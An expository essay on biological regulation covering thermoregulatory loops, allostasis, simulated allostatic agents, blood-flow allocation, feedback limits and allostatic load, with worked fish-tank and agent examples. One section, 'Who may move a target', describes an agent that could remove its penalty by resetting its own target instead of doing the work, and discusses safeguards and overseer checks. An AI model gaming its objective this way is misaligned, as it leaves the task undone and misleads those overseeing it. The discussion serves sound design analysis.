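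Physiologists cannot measure S directly, so they infer it from what the animal does. They can infer little from a rise in temperature alone, since a hot room and an infection can both cause one. The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls a change "forced" when something pushes the variable away from its defended level, and "regulated" when the defended level itself has moved. He distinguishes the two by whether the effectors oppose the change (forced) or assist it (regulated).

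| Situation | Core temperature | What the effectors do | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot room | Rises | Cool the body | Forced |
| Cold room | Falls | Warm the body | Forced |
| Onset of a fever | Rises | Warm the body | Regulated |
| Set point drops | Falls | Cool the body | Regulated |

Behavior is also an effector. In a chamber with a warm end and a cool end, an overheated animal will walk to the cool end, and one developing a fever will walk to the warm end. The same reasoning can apply before the variable changes. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues note in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* that women sweat and flush at the start of a menopausal hot flash before their body temperature changes. Earlier researchers explained this as a drop in the set point.

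The test works best while the temperature is changing. Once it reaches its new level, the effectors become less active, and the observer has to disturb the animal to find out which level it defends. The test also assumes that all the effectors push temperature in the same direction, which isn't always true. Ramsay and Woods cite Roberto Refinetti's argument that the body's daily clock raises and lowers core temperature through heat production and heat loss, while the animal's choice of warmer or cooler places works against the cycle. By Gordon's test, the daily rise would then be regulated if judged by heat production and loss, but forced if judged by the animal's choice of place.

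### Opposing responses in one animal

In earlier models, such conflicts could not occur, because signals from temperature sensors all over the body converged on one circuit in the brain, which turned on the warming responses and held back the cooling ones, or the reverse. The physiologist John Bligh compared this to the reflex that relaxes one muscle of a limb while the opposing muscle contracts. In 1986 a researcher named Smullin built a working physical model of the circuit, which showed that such a circuit could regulate temperature efficiently, but not that animals have one.

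Carlisle and Ingram published evidence against a single central controller of body temperature in 1973. In pigs, they warmed either the spinal cord or the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, while cooling the other. The animals produced warming and cooling responses at the same time. A controller that combined the two signals into one estimate should have triggered one kind of response or neither, but not both.

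In 1978, Evelyn Satinoff proposed the general conclusion that each effector has its own integrator and that body temperature reflects the sum of what the active loops do, even when they oppose each other. She accepted that a normal animal in a hot or cold place would never show such opposing behavior. Ordinary weather rarely warms the brain while cooling the spinal cord, so the separate loops usually receive compatible signals and look as though something is coordinating them.

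Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, reviewed the later evidence for separate loops. Nerve tracing in rats shows that shivering, narrowing of skin blood vessels and heat production in brown fat each have their own pathway from the brain, though the pathways share some parts. Rats with damage to the preoptic area of the hypothalamus can still seek out warm or cool places, although their automatic responses to temperature depend on that area. The loops also weight the sensors differently. Behavior depends more on skin temperature, which gives early warning of trouble, while responses that use up water or energy, such as sweating and shivering, depend more on core temperature.

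Romanovsky's most direct evidence is that the thresholds of different effectors can move separately. When bacterial toxins send a rat into shock, its brain must be about 2 °C cooler than usual before the rat starts to produce extra heat. The temperature at which it widens the blood vessels in its tail to lose heat drops by a few tenths of a degree at most. A shift in a common set point should have moved both thresholds by the same amount. Critics reply that an animal in shock needs narrow blood vessels to maintain its blood pressure, so it can no longer use them to control its temperature. Romanovsky answers that the thresholds still moved independently, whatever the reason, and that this is hard to reconcile with a single controller.

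He also proposed calling the level at which body temperature settles a "balance point" instead of a "set point". No part of the body needs to store this level, compute an average temperature or compare the two.

### Two loops in a fish tank

A heater and a cooler in a fish tank can show how this works. Each has its own thermometer in the water, and there is no connection between them. The heater supplies 4 units of heat for every degree that the water is below 24, and the cooler removes 4 units for every degree above 26. The tank also exchanges 1 unit with the room for every degree of difference between them. If T is the water temperature and E is the room temperature, the water stops warming or cooling when

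E − T + 4·max(0, 24 − T) − 4·max(0, T − 26) = 0

In a 15-degree room, the water settles at 22.2 degrees, where it loses 7.2 units to the room and gets 7.2 from the heater. In a 35-degree room it settles at 27.8. In a 25-degree room it stays at 25 with both devices idle. The room varies by 20 degrees and the water by less than 6, although neither device has a target for the tank as a whole.

The gap between the thresholds also keeps the two devices from ever running at the same time. When the heater is on, the water is below 24, which is too cold to start the cooler. In Romanovsky's account, the body's loops coordinate in the same way, because each one changes the temperature that the others sense. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar gap between thresholds in animals, perhaps staggered by how much of the body's resources each response uses. As a person warms up, for example, blood flow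 to the skin increases before sweating begins.

The balance point can move for several reasons. In the 15-degree room, raising the heater's threshold from 24 to 25 moves the balance point from 22.2 to 23. Keeping the threshold at 24 and raising the heater's gain from 4 to 9 moves it to 23.1. Somebody who saw only the thermometer might conclude in both cases that the tank had a new target.

Suppose someone sets the heater's threshold to 28 and leaves the cooler's at 26. In a 27-degree room, the heater supplies 4 units, the cooler removes 4, and the water stays at 27, as it would with both devices unplugged. Both run continuously for no benefit, and the thermometer reading gives no sign of a problem.

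### The armadillo that warms up in the cold

In both the tank and Hammel's equation, cold surroundings leave the regulated temperature a little low. But in a 1961 study by Johansen, armadillos exposed to air at −5 °C shivered so hard that their rectal temperature rose as much as 3 °C above its level in comfortable surroundings.

This puzzled Hammel, because heat loss from the core was supposed to drive the shivering, and the core was now too warm. In 1989 he and Mercer found that the extra heat production and raised temperature lasted through a three-hour exposure, so the rise was not a brief overshoot. They also found that an armadillo's core is about as sensitive to temperature as that of other mammals, which ruled out the possibility that the animals were failing to detect the warmth.

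Mercer and Hammel offered a raised set point as one explanation, and Gordon's test would also indicate one, since the temperature rises and shivering contributes to the rise. Ramsay and Woods think it more likely that sensors near the skin drive at least part of the response. The skin stays cold however warm the core becomes, so the signal to produce heat continues.

The fish tank behaves like the armadillo if the heater's thermometer is in the room instead of the water. Suppose the heater supplies 1.5 units for every degree the room is below 25, and the cooler works as it did at first. In a 25-degree room, the water is at 25. In a 15-degree room, the heater supplies 15 units, although 10 would keep the water at 25. The water settles at 26.8, with the cooler removing 3.2 units. The colder room has made the water warmer, and the two devices are working against each other.

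Ramsay and Woods suggest that the armadillo's warming and cooling responses may compete in this way, but they cite no measurements of the cooling responses. Other researchers have since reported that cold can raise core temperature, so the armadillo is not unique. It is also unclear whether the response is a mistake. Hammel thought it looked excessive and wondered what the animal gained from it.

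### Allostasis as regulation gone wrong

Ramsay and Woods use such cases to propose redefining allostasis, which usually means predictive regulation, as a disordered form of regulation identified by what the effectors do. An effector may overcorrect while the disturbance is still present, as in the armadillo, or stay active after the disturbance has ended and hold the variable away from its old level. Effectors may also compete because something has triggered them in a way they did not evolve to handle. Ramsay and Woods find the same overcorrection in animals and people repeatedly exposed to certain drugs.

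Under this definition, a failed prediction is not allostatic. If a familiar room triggers a response to heroin but no heroin follows, Ramsay and Woods count that as an ordinary homeostatic error.

Ramsay and Woods's proposal usefully tells researchers what to measure. As the overlapping heater and cooler show, it may be impossible to tell from the value of the regulated variable how much effort goes into maintaining it. But the boundary they draw is hard to apply. They don't count Refinetti's daily conflict between effectors as allostasis because it is a normal feature of how warm-blooded animals evolved, so a researcher has to judge an animal's evolutionary history as well as measure its effectors. The fish tank also overcorrects just by responding strongly to an early signal, which suggests that the armadillo may not need a separate theory. Ramsay and Woods call their criteria speculative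 and expect to revise them.

### Sterling's case for central control

The brain has a much larger role in Sterling's version of allostasis, where its predictions override local feedback. His chapter in Schulkin's edited volume describes experiments in which John Mason measured many hormones at once in awake monkeys. Even a mild demand for attention raised the hormones that release stored energy and lowered those that build up reserves. Sterling also notes that several hormones that raise blood pressure act on brain regions that stimulate a hunger for salt, so the animal's body chemistry and behavior both help raise blood pressure.

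Sterling also describes a diabetic child who had been hospitalized 23 times in two years for a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Drugs that block some of the effects of adrenaline had not helped. The relapses stopped after therapists encouraged the parents to express their disagreements directly rather than through the child. The case fits Sterling's view that signals from the brain can overwhelm a treatment aimed at the organs, but it involves only one child.

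This evidence shows that the brain can move many effectors together, but not that it chooses a target and steers toward it. A hormone could shift the thresholds of a dozen loops at once while each loop kept working separately. Romanovsky's loops run through the brain too, and Ramsay and Woods allow for signals from elsewhere to adjust them. The disagreement is therefore over whether anything in the brain represents the level as a whole and directs the responses toward it. Romanovsky reports that no experiment has ever found such a coordinator for temperature. He thinks decentralized control is also likely for blood pressure, Sterling's main example, but offers much less evidence.

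Romanovsky's later review, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), describes separate loops as the consensus view and calls them a "dynamic federation". *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* takes much the same view, in which each effector has its own threshold and a balance point emerges from them. But *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* still describes a thermostat in the hypothalamus that coordinates everything through a set point. The full title of *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* calls the newer view difficult to teach, and its author recalls learning of it only while preparing a course.

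Mitchell and colleagues reject a master controller, but they defend negative feedback against Ramsay and Woods, who wanted to drop control theory from the subject. They would also keep "set point" as a name for the threshold of each effector. They say Hammel meant this in 1965, and that the single set point for the whole body was a later mistake. They admit that some findings remain unexplained. For example, slightly changing the temperature of a pig's hypothalamus can trigger the animal's full range of responses, yet in unrestrained pigs the temperature of the hypothalamus drifts by a whole degree with no apparent response.

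### Simulated agents that adjust their own targets

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, tested whether agents survive longer if they can move their own set points. Six simulated animals share a grid with one to four items of food. Each has a level of energy and a level of "socialness", both between 0 and 1, with initial set points of 0.7 and 0.8. The urge to eat grows with the shortfall in energy, and the urge to touch another agent grows with the shortfall in socialness. Seeing food or company strengthens the corresponding urge. The agent acts on the stronger urge.

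The homeostatic agents keep both set points fixed. In the allostatic agents, a signal C, modeled on cortisol, moves the energy set point I:

dC/dt = 0.005 × (average shortfall − average resources in view)

dI/dt = −2 × dC/dt + 0.001 × (0.7 − I)

A rise of 0.05 in C quickly lowers the set point from 0.7 to about 0.6. If C then stays level, the set point moves halfway back in about 700 steps. The set point therefore responds more to worsening conditions than to bad ones. It always stays between 0.5 and 1.

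A third group, the social allostatic agents, also has a signal modeled on oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Grooming raises this signal, which makes differences in rank matter less and raises the level of C at which an agent becomes stressed. Stressed agents may attack others of lower rank.

Khan placed each type of agent in three worlds. One always had four items of food, one cycled gradually between four and one, and one switched abruptly between four and one every 2,000 steps. Each of the nine combinations ran 24 times for 30,000 steps. An agent lived as long as its energy stayed above zero. On average, the allostatic agents lived 13 percent longer than the homeostatic ones, with a margin of error from almost zero to 26 percent. The social allostatic agents lived 29 percent longer than the homeostatic ones, with a margin from 18 to 40 percent. These advantages were larger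 where the food supply varied more.

This comparison is more useful than Khan and Lowe's earlier one because it includes agents with fixed set points and no ability to predict. The cause of the advantage is still uncertain. Khan tried only one fixed energy set point, so a different one might have done as well. The social agents differ from the others both in how they perceive rank and in how easily they become stressed, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. C depends on present shortfalls and the resources in view, so it contains no explicit forecast of the next shortage, although Khan describes the adjustment as anticipatory.

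Khan also measured stability as the average distance between the agents' internal variables and their set points. The social agents did significantly better than the homeostatic ones, while the plain allostatic agents did not. This measure favors agents that can move their set points, a bias that length of life doesn't have. If an agent has an energy of 0.5 and its set point drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the distance falls from 0.2 to zero, but the agent has no more energy than before.

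Another result is hard to interpret because Khan reports that the social agents' stress threshold averaged 0.45 in the world with abrupt changes, but the published formula cannot produce a value below 0.5. The model also has no penalty for constant readjustment, which Khan calls a critical limitation, since under most accounts of allostasis such readjustment should cause wear.

### Who may move a target

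The flaw in the stability measure would be more serious in an agent that acts on it. Suppose an agent running the fish tank receives a penalty for every degree between the water temperature and the target, and is allowed to change the target. If the room is cold and the water is at 22 degrees, the agent could run the heater harder, but it could also set the target to 22, which would remove the penalty immediately and leave the fish cold.

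In a fever, the target temperature changes because of an infection, which is outside the temperature loop. In Khan's agents, the signal that moves the target comes partly from the agent's own shortfall, so an agent that fails to find food ends up with a lower energy target. It is probably safer to let a target move only in response to something other than the agent's failure to reach it. The designer can also judge the agent against limits the agent cannot change, such as the temperatures at which fish become ill. Khan's equations already include two further safeguards, a hard range for the set point and a steady pull back to its original value. These suggestions rest on analogy and arithmetic, and Khan's experiment did not test them as safeguards.

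The overseer of such an agent also needs to distinguish useful adaptation from drift, a change in target that nobody intended and nothing justifies. Vihinen, Casadio and Nair (2022), in *Generic model for biological regulation*, make a related distinction between a system that a large disturbance pushes into a new range and one that a regulator switches to a new state. To check what an agent is defending, the overseer can use Gordon's test, which involves nudging the variable and watching whether the agent returns it to the old level, returns it to the new one or lets it go. But the test shows only that a target has moved, so a fever would pass as a regulated change, and so would a target that an attacker had altered. The overseer therefore also has to ask what moved the target and whether it moves back when the cause has gone.

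Stability is a poor guide to what an agent is regulating. Mitchell and colleagues describe a sealed vacuum flask standing in a water bath with a thermostat. The temperature inside the flask varies less than that of the bath, but the thermostat controls only the bath. An overseer who looked for the steadiest quantity would pick the wrong one. Records of the effectors' activity would help the overseer find the regulated quantity, and would also show when a heater and a cooler were canceling each other out.

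### What a central controller adds

An agent made of separate loops has some practical advantages. If one loop fails, the variable drifts until it crosses the threshold of another loop, which can take over if it corrects the same kind of error. A designer can add a loop without rebuilding the rest, which is roughly how Ramsay and Woods think temperature regulation evolved. Responses that use few resources can start early, and those that use more can start late, without anything having to rank them.

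The main disadvantage of loops without a central target is that no single setting specifies the overall level. To move the tank's balance point by exactly one degree, its owner has to know both thresholds, both gains and the temperature of the room. With a central target, the owner could change one number, and an overseer could check it. But an error in that number, or an attacker who changed it, could misdirect every effector at once.

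Separate loops also depend on sensing one another's effects. The heater and the cooler avoid working against each other because both respond to the water's temperature. A heater and an air pump share no such signal, even though warming the water drives out the oxygen that the pump supplies. Spacing out their thresholds cannot prevent that conflict, because the thresholds apply to different variables.

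## Sharing capacity among competing needs

A heater and an air pump can work against each other because both act on the same water. Needs in a body also conflict when they draw on the same limited supply. Running, digesting lunch and keeping cool rely on different organs, but all three need blood, and a single heart pumps it.

### Borrowed blood

Sterling's chapter in Schulkin describes how blood flow shifts during hard exercise. At rest, the skeletal muscles receive about 1.2 liters of blood a minute, a fifth of what the heart pumps. At peak effort they receive about 22 liters, nine tenths of a much larger output. Most of the increase comes from the heart pumping more, but about a tenth of the flow to muscle is diverted from other organs, which Sterling calls a short-term loan.

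The kidneys and the digestive organs temporarily give up the most blood flow. Each group's share falls from about 20 percent of the heart's output to 1 percent. Because the output has roughly quadrupled, the flow to each falls less steeply, from about 1.2 liters a minute to a quarter of a liter. Together, these reductions free nearly 2 liters a minute, which agrees with the figure for the kidney and liver in the review *Matching of O2 Utilization and O2 Delivery in Contracting Skeletal Muscle*.

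Muscles have to borrow blood flow from other organs because they can store fuel but very little oxygen. A reserve of blood would not help, since at peak effort the lungs are already loading oxygen as fast as they can. To supply the muscles without borrowing, the body would need larger lungs, a larger heart and a larger gut to feed them, and most of this extra capacity would sit idle most of the time. Sterling compares the arrangement to a power grid, which needs less generating capacity than its users would need separately. The saving depends on current information about each user's demand and good predictions of how it will change, which he takes as another argument for central control.

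Sterling says the brain cannot give up blood to other organs, because losing its supply for a few seconds causes unconsciousness. But blood flow to the brain does vary during exercise, as Travers, Kippelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans*. It rises by 15 to 35 percent in light and moderate exercise, then falls back toward its resting level in hard exercise. During long exercise in the heat, it drops by 15 to 25 percent, but the brain's oxygen use stays about the same because the brain takes more oxygen from each liter of blood. The body therefore protects the brain's oxygen supply more strictly than its blood flow.

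Even with the loans, the heart could not supply every muscle at once. Muscle working in isolation can take 3 to 4 liters of blood per kilogram each minute. At that rate, 10 kilograms of muscle with its blood vessels fully open would need at least 30 liters a minute, more than the heart in Sterling's example pumps. The review *Matching of O2 Utilization and O2 Delivery* describes a study of cross-country skiers, who have highly trained arms and legs. If the vessels in all four limbs had opened fully, average blood pressure would have fallen to about 75 millimeters of mercury. During maximal exercise, nerves kept the vessels partly closed. This gave each limb less blood than it could have used but kept the pressure that supplies the brain at about 95.

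### After a meal or in the heat

Organs can give up only the blood they don't need. After a meal, the gut needs blood to carry away what it has digested, and in warm weather the skin needs blood to release heat. *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018) gives an example of an informed decision: if the gut is empty, its blood goes to the muscles, and otherwise the blood comes from the kidney.

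Studying each need alone can be misleading, as the body's response to heat shows. Travers and colleagues report that severe heating of a resting person adds about 1 liter a minute to the blood flow in a leg. When the same people exercise one leg, the same heating adds only half a liter. In cycling, which uses far more muscle, it adds nothing. Adding separately measured effects of heat and exercise would therefore overestimate the flow, with the largest error when the body is working hardest.

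If a person exercising in the heat also becomes dehydrated, blood flow to the working limbs drops by about 2 liters a minute, and flow to the skin, brain and internal organs drops by another 1.3 liters a minute in total. With less blood going to the skin, the body gets rid of less heat, which makes the overheating worse.

Sometimes no division of the blood can meet every demand. Sterling interprets vomiting and fainting as ways the brain settles such conflicts by abandoning one demand. If someone has just eaten, the weather is warm and muscular effort is urgent, vomiting removes the meal. If cooling is more urgent than effort, the brain may give up standing. The heart slows, the vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the person collapses. Nausea and dizziness accompany these responses, and people remember them well enough to avoid getting into the same situation again.

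This explanation of vomiting is plausible, though Sterling cites no experiment for it. Fainting may have a simpler explanation. *Post-exercise Body Cooling* describes how vessels can stay wide open for hours after exercise, so that blood pools in the limbs and standing becomes harder to tolerate. A person who faints for this reason may simply have lost control of their blood pressure. Nesse, Labov and Madhavan (2025), in *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems*, likewise list fainting as a drawback of low blood pressure, which protects against heart disease. Lying flat helps blood reach the brain either way, but that doesn't show that the collapse evolved for this purpose.

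### One action, several variables

Needs can also conflict when nothing is scarce, because a single action can affect several variables. The standard example is the eating paradox, in which a meal maintains the body's fat but disturbs its blood sugar. The body reduces this conflict by releasing insulin early, and it also has some flexibility in when to eat.

Ramsay and Woods argue that the body regulates its store of fat, or something closely related to it, and that eating is only an effector. Fat changes slowly, so no single meal matters much. In George Collier's experiments, rats changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit whatever restrictions he imposed, and still kept a stable weight. Because changes in fat can be corrected later, an animal can fit its meals around variables that need more immediate regulation. It mainly adjusts how much it eats once a meal has begun.

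A regulator has less freedom when two variables are urgent at once. Sweating and panting cool an animal but use up water. Ramsay and Woods describe a hot, dehydrated animal that holds back these responses to protect the concentration of its blood, and lets its temperature rise.

### Matched capacities and the margin of safety

If organs share supplies, there is little point in one having much more capacity than the rest. If muscle could burn twice as much oxygen as the heart delivers, the excess capacity would be wasted, and the same is true of a heart that delivered more than muscle could burn. In 1981 Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel gave the name symmorphosis to the hypothesis that the body's parts match in this way. Sterling adds a modest safety margin, comparing an organism to an elevator cable just strong enough for its manufacturer to stay insured.

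Researchers first tested symmorphosis on the path oxygen takes through a mammal. According to the encyclopedia entry *symmorphosis*, the blood, heart, capillaries and mitochondria (the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy) matched the system's capacity well, but the lungs had spare capacity. The entry adds that most parts serve more than one system, so a part that looks too large for one job may be the right size for another.

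Later measurements in people fit symmorphosis less well. The review on *Matching of O2 Utilization and O2 Delivery* reports that mitochondria taken from muscle can use about twice as much oxygen as the muscle does during maximal exercise. *Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* also finds that mitochondrial capacity exceeds the oxygen supply, and presents this as a challenge to symmorphosis. In endurance athletes, mitochondria rather than oxygen supply may be the limit, according to a study cited in *Effects of high-intensity interval training with hyperbaric oxygen*.

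The heart muscle also has spare capacity. In an experiment that Travers and colleagues describe, researchers used electrical pacing to raise people's heart rates during exercise by about 20 beats a minute above normal. The muscle coped with the extra work, although each beat pumped less blood and total output did not rise.

Spare capacity at one stage may still be useful. In young rats, reducing both the oxygen supply and the capacity of the mitochondria impaired the muscle more than reducing either alone. If only the stage with the least capacity mattered, the second reduction should have made no difference. The evidence supports rough matching, with no organ many times too large, but not an exact fit or a standard safety margin that a designer could copy.

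Designers have another reason not to copy the body's margins. Nesse and colleagues point out that nobody designed the body, and that natural selection favors whatever passes on the most genes, often at the expense of health and long life. They also observe that bodies under stress often keep working in part, while machines tend to fail completely outside their design limits. A machine with margins as thin as a body's could therefore be much more fragile. Their engineering example is the Boeing 737 Max 8, whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was about to stall. The design had no backup sensors, and many pilots lacked the training to override the software, so faulty readings led to crashes.

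### What stronger feedback cannot do

A designer might hope to keep margins thin and rely on stronger feedback to correct errors quickly. Control theory sets a limit on this. Engineers sort disturbances by frequency, meaning how quickly they rise and fall. At each frequency ω, they divide the swing in the regulated variable with feedback by the swing without it. The result, |S(ω)|, is the sensitivity. A value below 1 means that feedback is suppressing the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that feedback is making it worse. Bode's sensitivity integral says that

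∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω ≥ 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Total suppression can therefore never exceed total amplification. The law is nicknamed the waterbed effect (Iglesias 2013, in *Systems Biology*) because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) states that the law applies when the controller is linear, keeps the system stable and does not use future values of the variable. Linear means that doubling the disturbance doubles the response, which is true of most living systems only for small deviations. The standard proof also requires the loop's response to fade quickly enough at high frequencies. In theory, a loop with a single slow stage and no delay can avoid the law's limit, but real sensors and effectors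 usually add more lag than that.

The reserve with a steady drain, from the earlier worked example, obeys a version of the law for systems that move in steps. Suppose the drain now rises and falls around its average, either slowly (once every 60 steps) or quickly (once every 6). The sensitivity depends on the gain:

| Gain K | Slow drain | Fast drain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 2 |
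| 0.75 | 0.14 | 4 |

Raising the gain from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the slow swings by about two thirds and triples the fast ones. At every gain that keeps the reserve stable, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero, where S is the sensitivity function, so changing the gain can reduce swings at some frequencies only by increasing them at others.

Feedforward control can get around the limit if its forecast comes from a separate signal. Chandra and colleagues mention daily rhythms, which let an organism exploit regular changes in its surroundings, and sight and hearing, which warn it from a distance.

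### Oscillations in glycolysis

Chandra and colleagues applied this theory to glycolysis, the process by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Biologists had known since the 1960s that levels of the chemicals involved can rise and fall rhythmically in yeast, but nobody was sure why.

Glycolysis consumes two ATP molecules in its early steps and produces four in its later ones, so a cell that runs low on ATP has less of what it needs to make more. The cell controls the process partly through an early enzyme that ATP inhibits, so production speeds up when ATP falls. But that enzyme consumes ATP, so speeding it up first lowers ATP further.

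Chandra and colleagues reduced this to a model with two variables, the ATP level and a pool of intermediate chemicals. Let h be the strength of the feedback on the early enzyme, k the speed of the later reaction and g the strength of a second feedback on the later enzyme. With typical values for the other quantities, a small rise in demand lowers the ATP level by 1/(h − 1) times that rise, and the system is stable only if

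0 < h − 1 < k + 2g

With k = 3 and no second feedback, a 10 percent rise in demand lowers ATP by 10 percent at h = 2. At h = 3, ATP falls by only 5 percent but fluctuates more before settling. At h = 4, the system reaches its limit and oscillates. The cell can raise this limit by making k larger, which takes more enzyme, or by making g larger, which takes a more complex enzyme. Either change would allow steadier ATP but would take more resources to maintain.

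A two-variable model could be misleading, so they also proved a more general result. With any linear controller of the early enzyme, however elaborate, demand fluctuating at some frequency will disturb ATP by at least 1/(k + g) times the size of the fluctuation. Bode's integral also sets a stricter limit in a system that consumes its own product, because the amplification has to fit into a narrower band of frequencies. They conclude that the oscillation is a side effect of the trade-off between robustness and efficiency, with no purpose of its own, and that cells can avoid it by giving something up.

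The researchers tested the idea on yeast grown in ethanol, which lowers the amount of enzyme for the later reactions. They briefly starved the cells, then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling, as the model predicts for a low k, while cells grown in glucose did not. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition the researchers tried. Biologists had seen sustained oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions, which suggests that intact cells normally spend the resources to make enough enzyme to stay clear of the limit.

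The experimental result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the model is too simple to make precise predictions. *Thermodynamic optimality of glycolytic oscillations* (2021) takes a more favorable view of the rhythm and relates it to the body's pulses of insulin release, which disappear when glucose is too high. If those pulses are useful, oscillation has a function in at least some tissues. The mathematical limit holds whether or not it does.

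### Two tasks and one reserve

Artificial agents share computing power, time, money and the attention of the people who supervise them. Simple arithmetic can show that sharing these resources brings both savings and drawbacks.

Suppose an agent works for a company that looks after office fish tanks. It answers clients' messages and responds to alarms from the tanks. Each task normally needs 2 units of computing an hour, but in one hour out of 20 it needs 10. Covering each task's peak with a separate reserve would take 20 units. A shared reserve of 12 units covers one task's peak plus the other's normal load, and is 40 percent smaller.

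If the peaks are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 400, or about once every 17 days. If the same 12 units were split into two fixed halves, one task or the other would run short much more often, in nearly one hour out of 10. But fixed halves would prevent a surge in messages from ever delaying an alarm, while the shared reserve's rarer shortages affect both tasks together.

The peaks may not be independent, either. A power cut sets off alarms and also makes clients write in. If half of each task's peaks have a shared cause, the two tasks peak together in about one hour out of 40, ten times as often as before. The designer who chose 12 units by studying each task separately would not have seen this.

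What happens next depends on the work left undone. Suppose every unit left over becomes 1.5 units in the next hour, because clients write again and neglected tanks set off more alarms. If both peaks last one hour, the agent falls 8 units behind and catches up within two hours. If they last two hours, the size of the reserve decides whether it ever catches up:

| Hour | Work left over, reserve of 12 | Work left over, reserve of 14 |
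|---|---|---|
| 1 (both peaks) | 8 | 6 |
| 2 (both peaks) | 20 | 15 |
| 3 (normal) | 22 | 12.5 |
| 4 (normal) | 25 | 8.8 |
| 5 (normal) | 29.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 (normal) | 36.3 | 0 |

With 12 units, the backlog keeps growing after demand has returned to normal. As in glycolysis, a shortage makes the shortage worse. Two more units would prevent this, although they would look like waste in an ordinary hour, when the two tasks together use only 4.

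The agent could protect one task, somewhat as the body protects the brain's oxygen supply. If alarms always come first, they get their full 10 units during a joint peak and the tanks are safe. Messages still pile up, so the agent also needs a way to abandon work it can't finish, such as sending every client the same notice and clearing the queue. Sterling describes vomiting as a similar response, in which the body gets rid of a meal it can't finish digesting.

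Testing each task alone would not reveal any of this, because 12 units are enough for either peak. A tester would have to trigger both peaks at once and prolong them until the agent no longer recovered.

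## Allostatic load, the accumulated cost of regulation

A regulator can meet every demand and still lose some of its ability to meet the next one. In 1993 Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar called the wear that builds up in the body this way "allostatic load". *Association of Allostatic Load With All-Cause Mortality in Patients With Breast Cancer* (Obeng-Gyasi, Elsaid and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition, the "cost of chronic exposure to fluctuating or heightened neural or neuroendocrine response" that results from repeated or lasting challenges.

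The wear affects whatever produces the response, so the regulated variable may not show it. *The energetic cost of allostasis and allostatic load* (Bobba-Alves, Juster and Picard, 2022) describes how the wear develops. A real or imagined threat triggers a response that prepares the body for it. If the threat persists, so does the response, and blood sugar, blood fats and stress hormones stay high. The body then adapts to its own response. For example, arteries stiffen under high blood pressure, and tissues that receive too much of a hormone lose some of their receptors for it. Eventually the signaling between organs breaks down, a stage that McEwen and John Wingfield named allostatic overload in 2003.

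*A Comprehensive Overview on Stress Neurobiology* (Godoy, Rossignoli and colleagues, 2018) draws the distinction more simply, using "load" for the cumulative effects of stress in normal conditions and "overload" for those in pathological ones. Neither account gives a level at which load becomes overload.

### Four patterns of strain

In 1998 McEwen described four ways a useful response can become a burden. To see how they differ, suppose a stressful event requires 5 units of effort per hour for two hours, or 10 units in total.

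In repeated activation, each response is normal but there are too many of them. Ten such events in a month take 100 units.

When the body fails to habituate, the same harmless event keeps triggering the full response. For example, most people's cortisol response to public speaking fades with practice, but some people's does not. If a response starts at 10 units and halves each time, ten events produce a total of about 20 units, compared with 100 without habituation.

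When a response fails to switch off, it continues after the event has ended. A response that lasts ten hours instead of two takes 50 units for a single event.

In an inadequate response, one system does too little and others compensate. Cortisol normally restrains inflammation, so a person who releases too little of it may have too much inflammation. Someone who measured only cortisol would conclude that this person was under little strain.

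A record of total effort would not distinguish repeated activation from a failure to habituate, since both come to 100 units. But a person with repeated activation needs fewer stressful events, while a person who fails to habituate needs their response to weaken when the same stressor recurs.

### Overload and reactive scope

McEwen and Wingfield used energy to define overload, mainly with wild animals in mind. As *The Constrained Disorder Principle* sets out the framework, load is the sum of three energy costs:

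load = Eₑ + Eᵢ + Eₒ

Here Eₑ is the energy an animal needs to exist, Eᵢ is the energy it needs for routine activity, and Eₒ is the extra energy it needs for unpredictable events. A later version subtracts the energy the animal needs from the resources available to it. The result, called "perturbation resistance potential", indicates how close the animal is to an energy crisis.

Suppose a nesting bird can find 90 units of food a day. It needs 40 to exist and 35 for its routine, which includes feeding its chicks, so it has 15 to spare. A storm that adds 25 units to its needs leaves it 10 short. McEwen and Wingfield called this kind of shortfall type 1 overload. The bird can escape it by giving something up. If abandoning the chicks saves 15 units, the bird has 5 to spare again.

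In type 2 overload, the animal has enough food or too much, but social conflict or other lasting pressures keep the load high. McEwen and Wingfield thought this was common among people and captive animals. Type 2 overload triggers no emergency response that would end it, so relief depends on learning or a change in social conditions. The energy sum also can't detect it, because the animal isn't short of energy.

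In 2009 Michael Romero and colleagues proposed the reactive scope model, partly because they doubted that energy could serve as a common measure of stress. They instead took the level of whatever carries the response, such as a hormone or the heart rate, and divided it into four ranges. Predictive homeostasis covers ordinary daily and seasonal changes, and reactive homeostasis, the range above it, covers responses to unexpected events. Together they make up the animal's reactive scope. Levels above the scope do damage (homeostatic overload), and levels below it are too low to sustain life (homeostatic failure).

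The most useful part of the model for a designer is that the upper limit moves. Time spent in the reactive range causes wear, which lowers the level at which damage begins. Suppose a hormone normally varies between 5 and 20 units, and the animal can tolerate up to 60 in an emergency. After months of frequent emergencies, the limit might drop to 45, so a response of 50, which used to be safe, would do harm.

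*The integrated bioenergetic-interoceptive model of schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* suggests a similar but still hypothetical spiral in people with psychosis, in which a limited energy reserve makes each response more of a strain and the accumulating load shrinks the reserve.

### Stress and energy use

None of these models explains why a prolonged stress response should damage tissue. Bobba-Alves, Juster and Picard think it does so because a cell can convert only so much energy at a time, and the response uses some of it. If the response continues, less energy is left for growth, maintenance and repair, and damage builds up. On this account, the "load" is the extra energy the body has to use.

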